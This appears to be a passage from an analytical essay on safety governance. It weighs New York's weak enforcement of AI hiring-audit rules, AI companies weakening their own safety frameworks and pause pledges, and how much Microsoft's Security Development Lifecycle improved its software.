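The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and the way companies posted their results. These are possible violations that haven't been tested in court. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

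A more basic limitation was that all 32 companies in the review had published an audit. The department found them through lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. An employer that ignored the law completely wouldn't have been on those lists, so it was less likely to face a review than one that had tried to comply.

Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. An audit with a low impact ratio might help a rejected applicant win a discrimination case, which could cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It didn't answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because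 it had stopped using the tool.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of published audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate all the potential problems the auditors had found. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting, because it sells bias audits. If the department keeps waiting for complaints, enforcement will still depend on applicants suspecting that software rejected them and finding the right office to complain to.

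Either a separate safety section or a requirement at every stage can lack consequences, but the requirement at every stage is harder to enforce because inspectors have to examine work at each one. New York's inspectors only had to read a published document, and they still missed most of what the state's auditors found. A regulator that has trouble checking published documents will have more trouble checking training data and test records.

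### When the author can rewrite the rule

A company that writes its own safety framework can change a requirement before it has to meet it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. Some made their new commitments depend on what competitors do. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents these findings as a sign that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting alternative.

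xAI made its change between a draft and the final text. Stelling and colleagues note that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds and that the final version, from August 2025, left them out. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber evaluations. This doesn't prove that xAI removed the thresholds because of Grok 4, and a company may have good reasons to drop a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Without a log that explains each change, an outsider can't tell the difference.

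Separate company frameworks are the most exposed to weakening, since the same managers write the rule, decide whether the model meets it and approve the next version. A company that spreads safety duties through its own engineering manuals can rewrite those just as easily, probably with less publicity. Rules are better protected when an outside body writes them. A manufacturer can't delete a clause of IEC 61508, although it can lobby the committee. Legislators can also change their minds, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

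### Did Microsoft's lifecycle rules make its software safer?

Microsoft's experience with software security suggests, by contrast, that rules for every stage can change a product. In July 2004 the company launched its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security tasks for each phase of building software. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the main ones. During design, developers work out how someone might attack the program. While they write code, they scan it with tools that look for common mistakes, then review it and test its security. The process has been compulsory since 2004, according to Microsoft's *Security in Vista one step ahead*. Lipner and Howard worked in a specialist security unit, so product developers followed a process that a separate group had helped to write.

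Howard gave the best-known result in an interview published by Microsoft. Windows Server 2003, the first operating system built with large parts of the process, had 63 percent fewer critical or important vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports a similar drop in security bulletins, the notices Microsoft issues when it fixes flaws, from 62 for Windows 2000 to 24 for Windows Server 2003.

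These are large differences in the product itself, and no one has shown as much for NIST's AI framework or ISO/IEC 42001. But Windows Server 2003 came out before the process became compulsory, after an earlier security campaign that later served as a template. The figures are therefore evidence that the kind of work the process requires can help when it is done in an unusual effort with the leadership's attention. They are weaker evidence for a permanent rule that thousands of developers follow every day.

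The comparison is also between different years. A vulnerability is counted only after someone finds it, so the total depends on how many people are looking and what tools they have. The real improvement was larger than 63 percent if more people were searching in 2003 than in 2000, and smaller if they were busy with other products. Microsoft's bulletins for all its products fell from 72 in 2002 to 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, and most of that drop came before July 2004, so something other than the compulsory process was already reducing the count.

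A later comparison has the same problem over a longer period. Softpedia's *The Ultimate Reason to Upgrade to Vista* reports that Microsoft's Jeff Jones found fewer vulnerabilities in Windows Vista in its first year on the market, 2007, than in Windows XP in its first year, 2002. Programming and attackers' methods also changed in the five years between the two figures.

Microsoft also had an interest in the result. It chose which products and periods to compare, and a company that rates the severity of its own flaws can affect a count of "critical or important" ones without falsifying anything. A more convincing test would have an outsider attack the old and new versions with the same tools at the same time. In Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, Lipner cites a roughly similar test by the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who fed programs faulty data to see whether they would break and found significantly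 fewer flaws. His results are better evidence than the bulletin counts because Microsoft didn't run the tests, although it chose to cite them.
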